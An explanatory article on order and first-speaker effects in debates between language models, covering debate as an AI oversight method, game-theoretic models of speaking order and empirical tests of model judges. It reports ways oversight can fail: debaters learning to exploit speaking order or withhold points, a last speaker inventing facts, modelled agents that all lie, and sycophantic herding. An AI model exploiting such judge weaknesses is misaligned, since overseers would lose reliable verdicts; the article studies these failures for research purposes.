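# First-speaker and positional bias in debates between language models

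## What a debate between models is, and what "order" means in it

In a debate between language models, two or more AI systems that write text argue over a question until a judge or a vote settles on an answer. Researchers use such debates to check the work of AI systems and to get better answers from them. One model has to speak first, and whoever reads the debate has to read one speech before another. An order effect is any change in the outcome caused by changing only the order. "Positional bias" is a looser name for these effects, and first-speaker bias is one of them.

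A machine key is a small piece of metal that locks a wheel or gear to its shaft. As part of a larger experiment in *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) asked three models what engineers go by when they choose a key's profile dimensions from the standards. The correct answer is the shaft's diameter, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives when it answers alone. The other two, both copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prefer the key's thickness. The models talked for four rounds and took a majority vote. When the weaker copies spoke first, the stronger model chose thickness on its first turn without ever bringing up diameter, and the group's answer stayed wrong through the final vote.

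One question proves little, but the same trio went through 200 questions from the same graduate-level benchmark in both orders. On the questions where the two sides disagreed beforehand and the group ended on one of their answers, the stronger model's answer won 80% of the time when it spoke first and 22% of the time when it spoke last. The models, the questions and the rules were the same, and reversing the order turned the usual winner into the usual loser. (This is the widest swing of any pairing in the study.)

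### Two debaters and a weaker judge

That group had no judge. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, human or model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, brought this idea into AI safety as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided. People can train a system by showing it what to do or, if they can't do the task themselves, by saying which of its attempts they prefer. Both methods become unreliable once an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. Debate therefore adds a second system to point out the flaw. Since the alleged flaw may be bogus, the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute has narrowed to something the person can check.

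Both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, after which the judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

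Debate can help a weak judge because the judge follows only one path through the argument, and an opponent with every reason to find the weakest point chooses that path. The paper's clearest example is about counting primes. Debater A states how many primes there are below some enormous number, far more than the judge could count. If that total is false, at least one of A's figures for the lower and upper halves of the range must also be false, and debater B names the bad half. A then has to split that half, B again names the bad part, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range up to 2^n, this takes about n halvings, while a direct count would mean going through 2^n numbers.

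Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a general version. Let H be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one advocate, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some statement x makes the judge say yes to question q. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some statement x makes the judge say yes whatever the reply y. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe this class is far larger than what H could settle alone. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy only. It assumes perfect debaters and a judge who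 makes no mistakes at the last step, whereas an order effect can cause a real judge to make a mistake there.

A biased verdict does more damage here than in a debating club because the verdict is the training reward. Training strengthens whatever the winner did, so a judge who favours the first speaker rewards speaking first, whether the speech is true or false. The plan is also to drop the debate after training, when the system can just state its answer. Any bias from training then remains in the answers, with no debate transcript to check for it. Irving and colleagues warned that the asymmetry between the players could produce "a significant first mover advantage or disadvantage", and added that one could at least measure it.

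Order effects measured so far may not hold for debaters trained to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weak models as stand-ins for human judges. ("Scalable oversight" is the search for training methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.) They note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts, but their experiments used ready-made models without that training. Any order effect in such an experiment therefore comes from debaters that haven't been trained to use their place in the speaking order. Training might shrink the effect, or it might teach debaters to hold back their best point until nobody can answer it.

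### A group that has to give one answer

In a joint-answer debate, several models exchange and revise answers, and the group's final answer comes from a vote or from consensus. The machine-key group held a debate of this kind. Most papers call it "multi-agent debate", but *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of the term. Some papers require the models to reach a common answer, others don't, and some add a judge. The debates usually end with a vote.

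The purpose here is to get a more accurate answer when the models are used, without collecting new training data. Unlike in Irving's proposal, the debate is not a way to supervise a model, and it does not matter which model's answer prevails as long as it is right.

The instructions to the models differ accordingly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, ran judged debates and told their debaters that they could not concede or abandon their stance before the end. Xu and colleagues told each model to take the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. "First-speaker advantage" therefore means that a judge sided with the debater who opened, while the opponent kept its stance throughout, or, in a group that votes, that later speakers gave up their own answers. It would be a mistake to apply a percentage from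 one setting to the other, since the first reflects a weakness in the judge and the second a weakness in the later speakers.

### Who has read what

A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn from each. In a sequential debate each speaker has everything said so far, including earlier speeches from the same round. In a simultaneous debate the debaters write each round's speeches without seeing one another's speeches from that round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, call the same two arrangements "round-robin" and "synchronous". For debaters A and B over two rounds they look like this:

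```
SEQUENTIAL                         SIMULTANEOUS

A1  has read: question             A1  has read: question
B1  has read: question, A1         B1  has read: question

A2  has read: question, A1, B1     A2  has read: question, A1, B1
B2  has read: question, A1, B1,    B2  has read: question, A1, B1
              A2
```

In the sequential column, B can answer both of A's speeches, while A can answer only one of B's. Carro and colleagues describe this as giving B an extra opportunity to attack and a final word that A cannot refute. In the simultaneous column, each debater can answer one of the other's speeches, and both closing speeches go unanswered. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) offers a formal game-theoretic model of debate that could be used to study how much an unanswerable last speech should be worth.

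Writing simultaneously puts the debaters in equal situations, but one speech still has to come first on the page the judge reads.

### Three orders under one name

"Position" in this literature can mean speaking order, presentation order, or the order of the answer options in the judge's prompt, and papers do not always specify which.

Speaking order is the order in which the debaters write their speeches. Changing it changes what the later speaker can respond to, so the speeches change too. To test its effect, an experimenter has to rerun the whole debate with the other side opening (a regenerated swap).

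Presentation order is the order in which a reader sees speeches that already exist. In a presentation swap, an experimenter shows a judge the same speeches in the opposite order, without changing their wording. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, judges received each debate both with the argument for the correct statement first and with that argument second.

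A presentation swap works well on simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, it puts B's reply before the speech it replies to. Carro and colleagues did not swap their sequential debates because the result would have been incoherent, and let the other side open instead. This is reasonable, but it changes both which debater writes first and which one the judge reads first, so a difference in results can't be attributed to either change alone.

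"Order" also applies to the possible answers listed in the prompt, which a model judge usually reads before any speech. The judge's prompt in the same study lists the two stances, identifies the debater defending each, gives the transcript, and then lists the stances again in the instructions for the reply. Some models may lean towards whatever comes first on a list, or towards a label such as "A". If the first speaker always defends the first-listed answer, that habit will look like a preference for first speakers. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide hard appeal cases after reading both parties' arguments, and their order test reversed the parties and the arguments together. Such a test can show that order matters, but not whether the effect comes from the order of the parties or the order of the arguments.

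### Counting wins and counting correct verdicts

The win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater or side. Carro and colleagues give a debater a score of 1 on each question where the judge picks its answer and 0 on each of the others, and then take the average. If $w_i$ is the score on question i and there are N questions,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}{N}$$

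A value of 0.5 means the debaters are even. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each debater usually defends both answers and the results are averaged. This removes the advantage of having the easier answer, but it doesn't remove any advantage from speaking order unless the debaters also swap places.

A debate without a judge has no verdict, so Xu and colleagues compare the group's final answer with what each side answered alone. They use solo answers because a model's stated answer during a debate may already reflect what it has just read. They keep only the questions where the solo answers differ and the group ends on one of them, then count how often each side's answer stands. The 80% and 22% above are rates of this kind.

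Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, so it applies only to questions that have one. Kenton and colleagues could check verdicts against the labels in their datasets, but Carro's team used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, so they could not report accuracy.

Overall accuracy can also hide an order effect. Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the correct side speaks first and a₂ its accuracy when the correct side speaks second, and suppose the correct side speaks first in half the debates. Overall accuracy is then (a₁ + a₂)/2. The first speaker wins when it is correct and the judge rules correctly, or when it is wrong and the judge rules incorrectly, so its win rate is (a₁ + 1 − a₂)/2, or 1/2 + (a₁ − a₂)/2. A judge with a₁ = 75% and a₂ = 65% has the same 70% overall accuracy as a judge with a₁ = 100% and a₂ = 40%, but the first speaker wins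 55% of debates with the first judge and 80% with the second.

Worse, the second judge would have scored perfectly if the correct side had always spoken first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), an experiment with human judges, balanced speaking order against which side was correct so it could estimate position effects separately.

### Whoever opens does not close

When two debaters alternate and have the same number of turns, the one who speaks first never speaks last. Most of the published numbers on speaking order are hard to interpret without keeping this in mind.

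There are reasons to expect an advantage for both the first and the last speaker. Irving and colleagues question whether any reply could change a judge's mind about a false opening statement the judge already believed. Their example of two debaters advising on a holiday shows how the last speaker could benefit. A proposes Alaska, and B proposes Bali, which is warmer. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and B answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the exchange stopped after any of these replies, the debater who had just spoken would be ahead. They consider it a failure of the method if the lead is still changing like this at the final statement, and suggest asking for the judge's opinion during the debate to detect the problem.

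Now suppose that opening adds f to a debater's chance of winning, that closing adds l, and that the two simply add up (a convenient assumption, and probably not quite true). Between equally good debaters, the first speaker's win rate is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + f - l$$

A measured 55% could mean that opening is worth five points and closing nothing, or that opening is worth 30 and closing 25. A measured 50% could mean that order is irrelevant, or that two large effects cancel. Running more debates makes the estimate of the difference more precise but doesn't separate the two effects. Adding rounds doesn't separate them either if the turns stay equal, though it may change f and l. Only a design that doesn't always give the opening to one side and the closing to the other, such as one with an odd number of turns, can begin to separate them.

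So a study reporting a first-speaker advantage and a study reporting a last-word advantage need not contradict each other. Both effects may be present in both studies, but a different one may be larger in each. The machine-key group's figures are also a net result. When the stronger model opened, one of the weaker copies had the last word in every round, but the advantage of opening was larger than any advantage of speaking last.

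## Why order should matter: results from game theory

Order can affect the outcome of a debate simply because the second speaker can adapt a reply to what came before, even when the judge remembers everything and weighs early and late speeches equally. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey showed this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a simplified game they call feature debate.

### Feature debate

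The game developed from an experiment by Irving and colleagues in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the lying program had to commit to its lie in advance.

In feature debate, a world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called its features. The question asks for the value of some function f of that list, also between 0 and 1. (For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no.) The debaters know every feature, while the judge knows only how probable each possible world is. Play goes as follows:

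1. Both debaters state an answer at the same moment, $a_1$ and $a_2$.
2. A random draw decides who argues first.
3. The debaters take turns. On each turn, the speaker reveals the true value of one feature that has not come out yet.
4. After N rounds (2N turns), the judge uses Bayes' rule to work out the average value of f across the worlds that still fit, weighting each world by its probability. This average is the judge's final belief, $\hat f$.
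5. Debater 1 scores $|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$ and debater 2 scores the negative of that, so the answer closer to the judge's belief wins.

Once the answers are in, the debater with the higher answer wants to push the belief up and the other wants to push it down. Call them High and Low, and suppose there is one round. If High opens with feature i, Low replies with whichever feature j brings the belief lowest. High therefore opens with the i that leaves Low the least room, and the belief ends at $\max_i \min_j \hat f(i,j)$. If Low opens, it ends at $\min_j \max_i \hat f(i,j)$. To compare the two, take any i and any j:

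$$\min_{j'} \hat f(i,j') \;\le\; \hat f(i,j) \;\le\; \max_{i'} \hat f(i',j)$$

The left side depends only on i and the right side only on j. The inequality therefore still holds when High picks the i that makes the left side as large as possible and Low picks the j that makes the right side as small as possible:

$$\max_i \min_j \hat f(i,j) \;\le\; \min_j \max_i \hat f(i,j)$$

High and Low each do at least as well closing as opening. The same swapping argument applies round by round in a longer debate. So if L is the final belief when Low closes and H is the final belief when High closes, then L ≤ H.

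By Lemma 8 in the paper, a debater who doesn't yet know the speaking order should give an answer between L and H, and every answer in that range is equally good. By Corollary 11, if both answers lie in the range, the debater who argues second has a last-mover advantage of exactly $|a_1 - a_2|$. If that debater gave the higher answer, the belief ends at H, which is at least as high as both answers, so it is closer to the higher one by exactly the difference between them. Drawing the speaking order at random makes the game fair on average, but the draw also decides which answer wins.

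Kovařík and Carey don't worry much about the unfairness, since a designer can randomise the order or have the debaters move simultaneously, but they see the last-mover advantage as a warning sign. If L and H are far apart, the truth can't be close to both, and optimal debaters may give an answer that is wrong by at least half the distance between them. Kovařík and Carey therefore propose the heuristic that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth when reversing the order changes the debaters' scores a lot.

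### An example with three features

Kovařík and Carey sketch an example in which the judge keeps changing sides but is confident after every speech. The question concerns three features, each either 0 or 1. The answer is their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The judge thinks each feature independently has a 1% chance of being 1. In fact all three are 1, so the answer is 1.

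| Relevant features shown | Judge's belief that the answer is 1 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0294 | 3 × 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.01³ |
| 1 | 0.9802 | 0.99² + 0.01² |
| 2 | 0.0100 | the last feature must be 1 |
| 3 | 1 | nothing left to guess |

The judge always expects the features still hidden to be 0, and each new 1 reverses the verdict. A debater who doesn't want to show one of the three can pass by revealing an irrelevant feature.

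With one round, the debater who speaks last decides the verdict. When High speaks last, it makes sure exactly one relevant feature has been shown, which leaves the belief at 0.98. When Low speaks last, it copies High. If High passes, Low passes too and the belief stays at 0.03. If High shows a feature, Low shows another and the belief falls to 0.01, so High does better by passing.

With two rounds, Low has to plan ahead. When Low closes, it does the opposite of High in each round, showing a feature if High passed and passing if High showed one. Each round then adds exactly one relevant feature. The first leaves the judge's belief at 0.98, which would be the worst result for Low if the debate ended there, and the second lowers it to 0.01. When High closes, it copies Low in the first round and does the opposite in the second, so the judge has seen one or three features by the end. Low can then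 hold the belief to 0.98 but no lower.

With three rounds, High has enough turns to show all three features alone, whatever Low does.

| Rounds | Final belief if Low closes | Final belief if High closes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.980 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap grows slightly and then vanishes. Proposition 9 in the paper generalizes the last row. If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough for the truth to win, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. With fewer rounds, adding one may not reduce the order effect, and a two-round experiment can't show whether a third round would remove it.

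Honesty is even a slight disadvantage in the one-round version. Suppose one debater gives the true answer, 1, and the other answers 0.5. The honest debater gains 0.46 when arguing second and loses 0.50 when arguing first, an average loss of about 0.02. The true answer lies just outside the range recommended in Lemma 8.

In most experiments, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the experimenters assign the answers, so Lemma 8 does not apply. The max-min inequality still does. If the rules had assigned the answers 1 and 0 in the XOR example, the closer would have won every debate of one or two rounds.

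### No gap does not mean no error

A debate can leave the judge without the right answer even when it has no order effect, so the absence of one is not a reason to trust the result. A smaller XOR question shows this. Take two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one round. Seeing only one feature doesn't help the judge predict the answer, so the judge's belief stays at one half unless both are revealed. The debater who would lose from full disclosure can prevent it by passing. The belief therefore ends at one half in either order, although the true answer is 0 or 1.

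The error is even larger in another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, where the answer is yes only if N + 1 features all equal exactly 1, though each could be any number between 0 and 1. The judge considers this so unlikely that their belief in yes stays at 0 until the debaters have revealed all of these features. When the answer is yes, the dishonest debater only has to talk about something else for N turns, and the judge's belief ends at 0, which is completely wrong, in both orders.

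A large order effect is therefore evidence against a debate, but a small one is little evidence in its favour. Evaluators still have to measure accuracy separately, using questions with known answers.

### When evidence adds up, and when it doesn't

Order stops mattering if the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. More exactly, once the true answer is given, learning one feature must tell the judge nothing about the others. Bayes' rule then becomes addition. If $p_0$ is the judge's starting log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of yes) and $e_j$ is the amount by which feature j shifts them,

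$$\text{final log-odds} = p_0 + e_{i_1} + e_{i_2} + \dots + e_{i_{2N}}$$

Each debater should play its N strongest arguments, which are the same whatever the opponent does. Hearing the other side first therefore doesn't help, L equals H, and there is a single best answer to give (Corollary 12).

Suppose the odds start even. One side has two arguments that multiply the odds of yes by 4 and by 3, and the other side has two that each halve the odds. After one round the odds are 4 ÷ 2 = 2, or 67%, whichever side goes first. All four arguments together would give odds of 3, or 75%, so the judge's estimate after one round is eight points too low.

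Reviews of a car may behave roughly like this, but rebuttals don't, because their force depends on what they rebut. Kovařík and Carey construct a question with hidden problems, each so improbable that the judge ignores it until someone proves it is real. Each problem has an equally improbable fix. Once a debater proves that a problem exists, the judge's belief drops to zero until the other side uses a turn to prove the fix. Kovařík and Carey use this construction to explain stalling, but it also shows the advantage of speaking last. With one round and two such problems, an honest debater who speaks first can prove only one fix in advance, so the opponent raises the other problem and wins. An honest debater who speaks last can answer whichever problem the opponent raised.

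### Lies, shrewder judges and anchoring

Debaters cannot lie in feature debate. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies because an opponent could point one out, and the judge could then check it and punish the liar. This reasoning doesn't hold for the last turn, because the opponent cannot reply. A language model that speaks last can invent a fact, so feature debate may understate the advantage of speaking last.

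Their judge is also naive in one respect. It updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater with a stake in the result selected it. A less naive judge would consider what the debater had left out, and the last-mover advantage might then disappear.

Speaking order can matter even when the judge draws every inference that the evidence allows. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, model a court with such a judge, where witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call the same ones. Their game usually has several equilibria (stable patterns of play), so they count a side as preferring a position only if every equilibrium there is at least as good for it as every equilibrium in the other position, and at least one is better. By that standard, neither side ever prefers to go first, but either may prefer to go second. In their example, a guilty defendant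 and some innocent ones can all produce the same weak item of evidence, and in the guilty case there is also a witness who proves guilt. If the defence opens with the weak item, a prosecutor speaking second can leave out the conclusive witness. The judge then can't tell the cases apart, finds guilt probable enough, and convicts the innocent along with the guilty. A prosecutor who has to speak first can't achieve this.

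The result depends on both sides having the same evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2017), gives examples in which the two sides hold different evidence and one does better by going first. For instance, the first speaker can call a witness available to both sides, which stops the second speaker from proving that it could have called that witness too. Two copies of one language model arguing from the same passage are close to the shared-evidence case. When debaters have read different documents, the theory gives no general reason to expect the second speaker to do better.

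None of these models contains a psychological order effect. In feature debate, the judge's final belief depends only on which features the debaters reveal, so swapping the order of presentation would never change the verdict. Kovařík and Carey add in a footnote that real debates might favour the first mover through framing or anchoring (an early claim affects how the judge interprets later ones). Carro and colleagues measured an advantage for the second debater in sequential debates. This is consistent with the last-mover result, but a judge who gives too much weight to the latest speech would also produce it.

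### Good rules can treat replies unequally

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, show that a judge following the best rule available can reach a different verdict when the same two arguments arrive in the opposite order.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, five aspects of a question each favour one side or the other, and the side with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five aspects and can't lie, but the judge has time for only two arguments, each proving that one aspect favours the speaker. The judge announces in advance a rule for which arguments will win. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein work out how few mistakes the best rule makes across the 32 possible combinations of aspects, counting a coin-toss verdict as half a mistake.

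| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One gives an argument, the other hears it and replies | 3 |

One rule that achieves three mistakes is:

| Opener's argument | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | 2 |
| Aspect 2 | 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | 4 |
| Aspect 4 | 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | 1 or 4 |

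The opener wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2 or only aspects 3 and 4 favour it, and wrongly loses when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 do. Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other as a reply, so whichever comes first prevails, even though the two carry equal weight as evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains at least one such pair.

The rule works because the choice of reply carries information. A closer who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 has in effect admitted that aspect 2 favours the opener. People seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with good news from one of four cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok, and no other city drew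 more than 21%, although nothing in the question made nearby cities more relevant. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels.

For debates between language models, this means that a verdict that changes when the order of arguments is swapped isn't necessarily a mistake. But it does little to justify the order effects of any actual judge. The optimal rule favours the earlier argument only for certain pairs, and it works because the debaters know the rule and choose their arguments accordingly. A model judge that generally favours whatever it reads first isn't following that rule, and untrained debaters haven't learned to account for its bias.

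In the comparison of formats, simultaneous speeches, one of Kovařík and Carey's remedies, raise the minimum number of mistakes from three to five because neither side can respond to the other. The loss may be small when the sides differ greatly in how much evidence they have. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) let both sides move at once and have the judge randomly rank all possible arguments beforehand, with the higher-ranked one winning. In their example, two economists must each submit four supporting cases, one choosing from 32 and the other from eight. The first has 35,960 possible submissions and the second has 70, so under a random ranking the second would hold the top-ranked one only about once in 515 debates.

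The judge's mistakes in Glazer and Rubinstein's model also arise because the debaters can present only bare evidence. If the opener instead has to name three aspects in its favour, and the closer wins only by proving one of those claims false, the judge never errs. The closer still speaks last, but can use that turn only to expose a false claim. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate works on the same principle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer protocol in which one debater can find a flawed sub-claim for the judge whenever the other's claim is false. Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, so a debater gains nothing by learning the opponent's strategy first. The earlier "prover-estimator" protocol guaranteed only that some answer would beat each dishonest strategy, and that answer might depend on the strategy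 in complicated ways.

### Who should speak first in a group

In a joint-answer debate, later speakers may keep quiet about what they know. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models a committee of experts who want to look well informed. Each receives a private hint about whether the answer is yes or no, and everybody knows how reliable each expert's hints are. The experts each speak once, in turn, and cannot prove what they say. A decision-maker then acts, the correct answer is revealed, and the experts' reputations rise or fall.

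An expert whose own evidence contradicts the prevailing opinion must judge which is more likely to be wrong. If the evidence is too weak to outweigh what earlier speakers have revealed, the expert protects its reputation by agreeing with them, which economists call herding. Listeners learn nothing from this agreement, because the expert would have said the same thing if its evidence had pointed the other way.

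Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four experts:

| Expert | How often its hint is right | Factor by which the hint shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 1.67 |
| B | 64.3% | 1.80 |
| C | 73.5% | 2.78 |
| D | 83.3% | 5.00 |

Suppose a committee starts from even odds, with A, B and C holding hints of yes and D a hint of no. Taken together, the hints favour yes by 8.33 to 5. If the members speak in order from weakest to strongest, A and B both say yes and the odds reach 3 to 1 for yes. C's hint is too weak to overturn those odds, so C would say yes whatever the hint was, and C's agreement gives the others no information. D's hint is strong enough, so D says no, the odds fall to 3 to 5, and the committee decides on no. If D speaks just before C instead, the odds are already 3 to 5 when C speaks. C's hint is strong enough to reverse them, so C says yes and the committee gets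 it right. If D speaks first, the odds are 5 to 1 for no, and each of the others is too weak to disagree.

Letting juniors speak first is an old remedy, and the Talmud has the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin give their opinions first in capital cases. But this order is not always the best, even when another order would bring out everything the decision-maker needs. With five experts of nearly equal ability, no order is sure to work. Once the first two agree, everyone else follows, even if the other three all have hints pointing the other way. Having the experts report simultaneously solves this problem when opinion starts out even. When opinion starts out lopsided, having them speak in sequence can work better, because a strong expert who disagrees with the initial leaning may bring opinion close enough to even that a weaker expert's hint counts.

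The machine-key trio looks like a case of herding, since the stronger model dropped its own answer after hearing two weaker ones. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, switching would make sense if the two earlier hints were independent and together outweighed the third. But two copies of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second answer adds much less evidence than an independent one would. The committee members in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model also know exactly how good their colleagues are, while a language model in a group usually doesn't. And language models have no careers to protect, so any herding must have another cause. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found that the agent starting a discussion wins more often than chance, and it points to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with positions that others have stated.

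Debaters can also benefit from following earlier speakers when a judge picks the winner. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, considers agents that choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then argue before a judge as naive as the one in feature debate. Each agent wants the judge to pick it and, very slightly, wants the judge to be wrong. The answer with more advocates wins, and the truth wins ties because it is slightly easier to support. With an even number of agents, a tie is possible, and reasoning backwards from the last agent leads all of them to tell the truth. With an odd number, there can be no tie, so their slight preference for error leads all of them to lie. The result requires every agent to foresee the choices of all the agents after it, which is a lot to expect of current language models.

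## Model judges shown the same debate in two orders

A language model judge often changes its verdict after a presentation swap, which would never happen in feature debate. Some experiments swap the order of the speeches, and others swap only their labels. Both keep the wording of the speeches the same, so any change in the verdict beyond random variation between runs comes from the judge.

### Moving the names in the instruction

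*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), an early study of this kind, used debates between people from debate.org, a website where one user argued for a proposition (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and readers voted on who was more convincing. From 77,655 debates, the researchers kept those of three to five rounds that nobody forfeited and that one side won by more than two votes. For the bias tests, they used a sample of 1,300 in which Pro and Con opened equally often, and the opener and the closer won equally often.

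The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each read a whole debate and then an instruction to name the winner by one of two labels. Liu and colleagues swapped the labels' order in that instruction, left the speeches in the same order, and repeated the test with four pairs of labels. This tests the order of the answer options, although people often cite it as a result about the order of speeches.

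With every pair, both models favoured the side the instruction named second. The table compares a run that always named Con second with a run that named the sides in random order.

| Labels for Pro and Con | GPT-3.5: verdicts moving to Con / to Pro | GPT-4: verdicts moving to Con / to Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86 / 25 | 54 / 6 |
| P and C | 205 / 16 | 39 / 9 |
| 1 and −1 | 124 / 38 | 45 / 15 |
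| Pro and Con | 79 / 34 | 63 / 11 |

With the labels P and C, a net 189 of GPT-3.5's verdicts shifted to Con, about 15% of the sample. About half the debates had the same listing in both runs, so swapping the listing in every debate would presumably shift twice as many. GPT-4's net shifts were between 2% and 4%.

The labels could matter more than their order. Liu and colleagues randomised the listing order and swapped the labels 1 and −1 between the sides. GPT-3.5 chose whichever side was labelled −1 both before and after the swap in 556 cases, and whichever side was labelled 1 in only 33. GPT-4 had the same preference (166 against 11). Both models also preferred B to A. The letters M and N, which people rarely use to rank things, produced little bias in GPT-3.5. If an experiment always labels the first speaker "A", a preference for the label B could therefore look like an advantage of speaking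 last.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before deciding is a common remedy for positional bias. In a small trial with GPT-3.5, this seemed to leave the bias towards the side named second in place and add a bias towards Pro, which the instruction named first. The two biases partly cancelled, and a prompt that looks unbiased for this reason may show a bias when something else about it changes.

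### The side that spoke last

Liu and colleagues also compared debates in which Pro spoke last with debates in which Con did. The closing side had won the readers' vote in half of the sample, but GPT-3.5 picked it as the winner in 63% to 67% of debates, depending on the labels. GPT-4 picked it in 53% to 55%.

This evidence is weaker than the swaps because it compares different debates. On debate.org as a whole, the closing side won the readers' vote 67.5% of the time. Closers there may argue better, since they can answer everything the other side said. Debates drew only seven to ten votes on average, so the worse side will have won some of them. If closers do argue better, a sample with equal numbers of vote wins for closers and openers would still contain more debates in which the closer deserved to win, and a perfectly fair judge would pick closers slightly more than half the time. That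 could account for all of GPT-4's lean toward closers, but GPT-3.5's is harder to explain that way.

### Swapping whole speeches

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) swapped the speeches themselves in debates between models. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, writing simultaneously for three rounds. The judge had not read the story. The prompts did not identify either debater as A or B, and each debater saw a transcript with its own arguments on top. No speech contained a letter or name that revealed its position, so Khan and colleagues could swap the two sides of a finished transcript and show it to the judge again.

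All the model judges tested had a positional bias, usually favoring debater A regardless of which answer A defended. The bias was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. The base version of GPT-4, which was not trained as an assistant, chose A every time when tested as a source of confidence estimates. The researchers had expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% on debates where swapping the order reversed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in those debates, but it was still above 98% in a reported 25% of them. An evaluator therefore can't find the affected verdicts just by looking for low confidence.

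Their swap changes the order of the answers, the order of the speeches and the letters A and B all at once, so it can show that a judge is biased, but not whether the judge prefers an early speech or the letter A. This didn't matter for their purpose, which was to measure how often debate leads a judge to the truth. They warned that a judge's accuracy could look better than it is without a balanced set of transcripts, so they judged every debate in both orders and averaged the results.

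Averaging results from the two orders gives a fair estimate of accuracy but doesn't improve the judge. A judge that changes its answer when the order is swapped is right once and wrong once. The 76% accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for their best model judge could mean reversals in 48% of debates and no mistakes in the rest, or no reversals and mistakes in 24%. Kenton and colleagues found that using both answer orders had little effect on accuracy, but that comparison can reveal a bias only if the correct answer was mostly in the same position in the single-order runs.

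### Stability, consistency and fairness

Judges are easier to compare when the share of verdicts they reverse is measured separately. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defined three measures and applied them to 15 models, which judged pairs of answers rather than debates. The tasks came from MT-Bench, which covers general questions and tasks, and DevBench, which covers software development. Each pair compared an AI system's answer with a fixed baseline, which was another model's answer on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench.

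*Repetition stability* measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt several times. The score for each prompt is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and these scores are averaged over prompts. Shi and colleagues used only three runs, which makes high scores easier to get. With two options, a judge that decided by coin toss would score 0.75 on average.

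*Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer before and after the swap. A judge that chose by coin flip would score 0.5.

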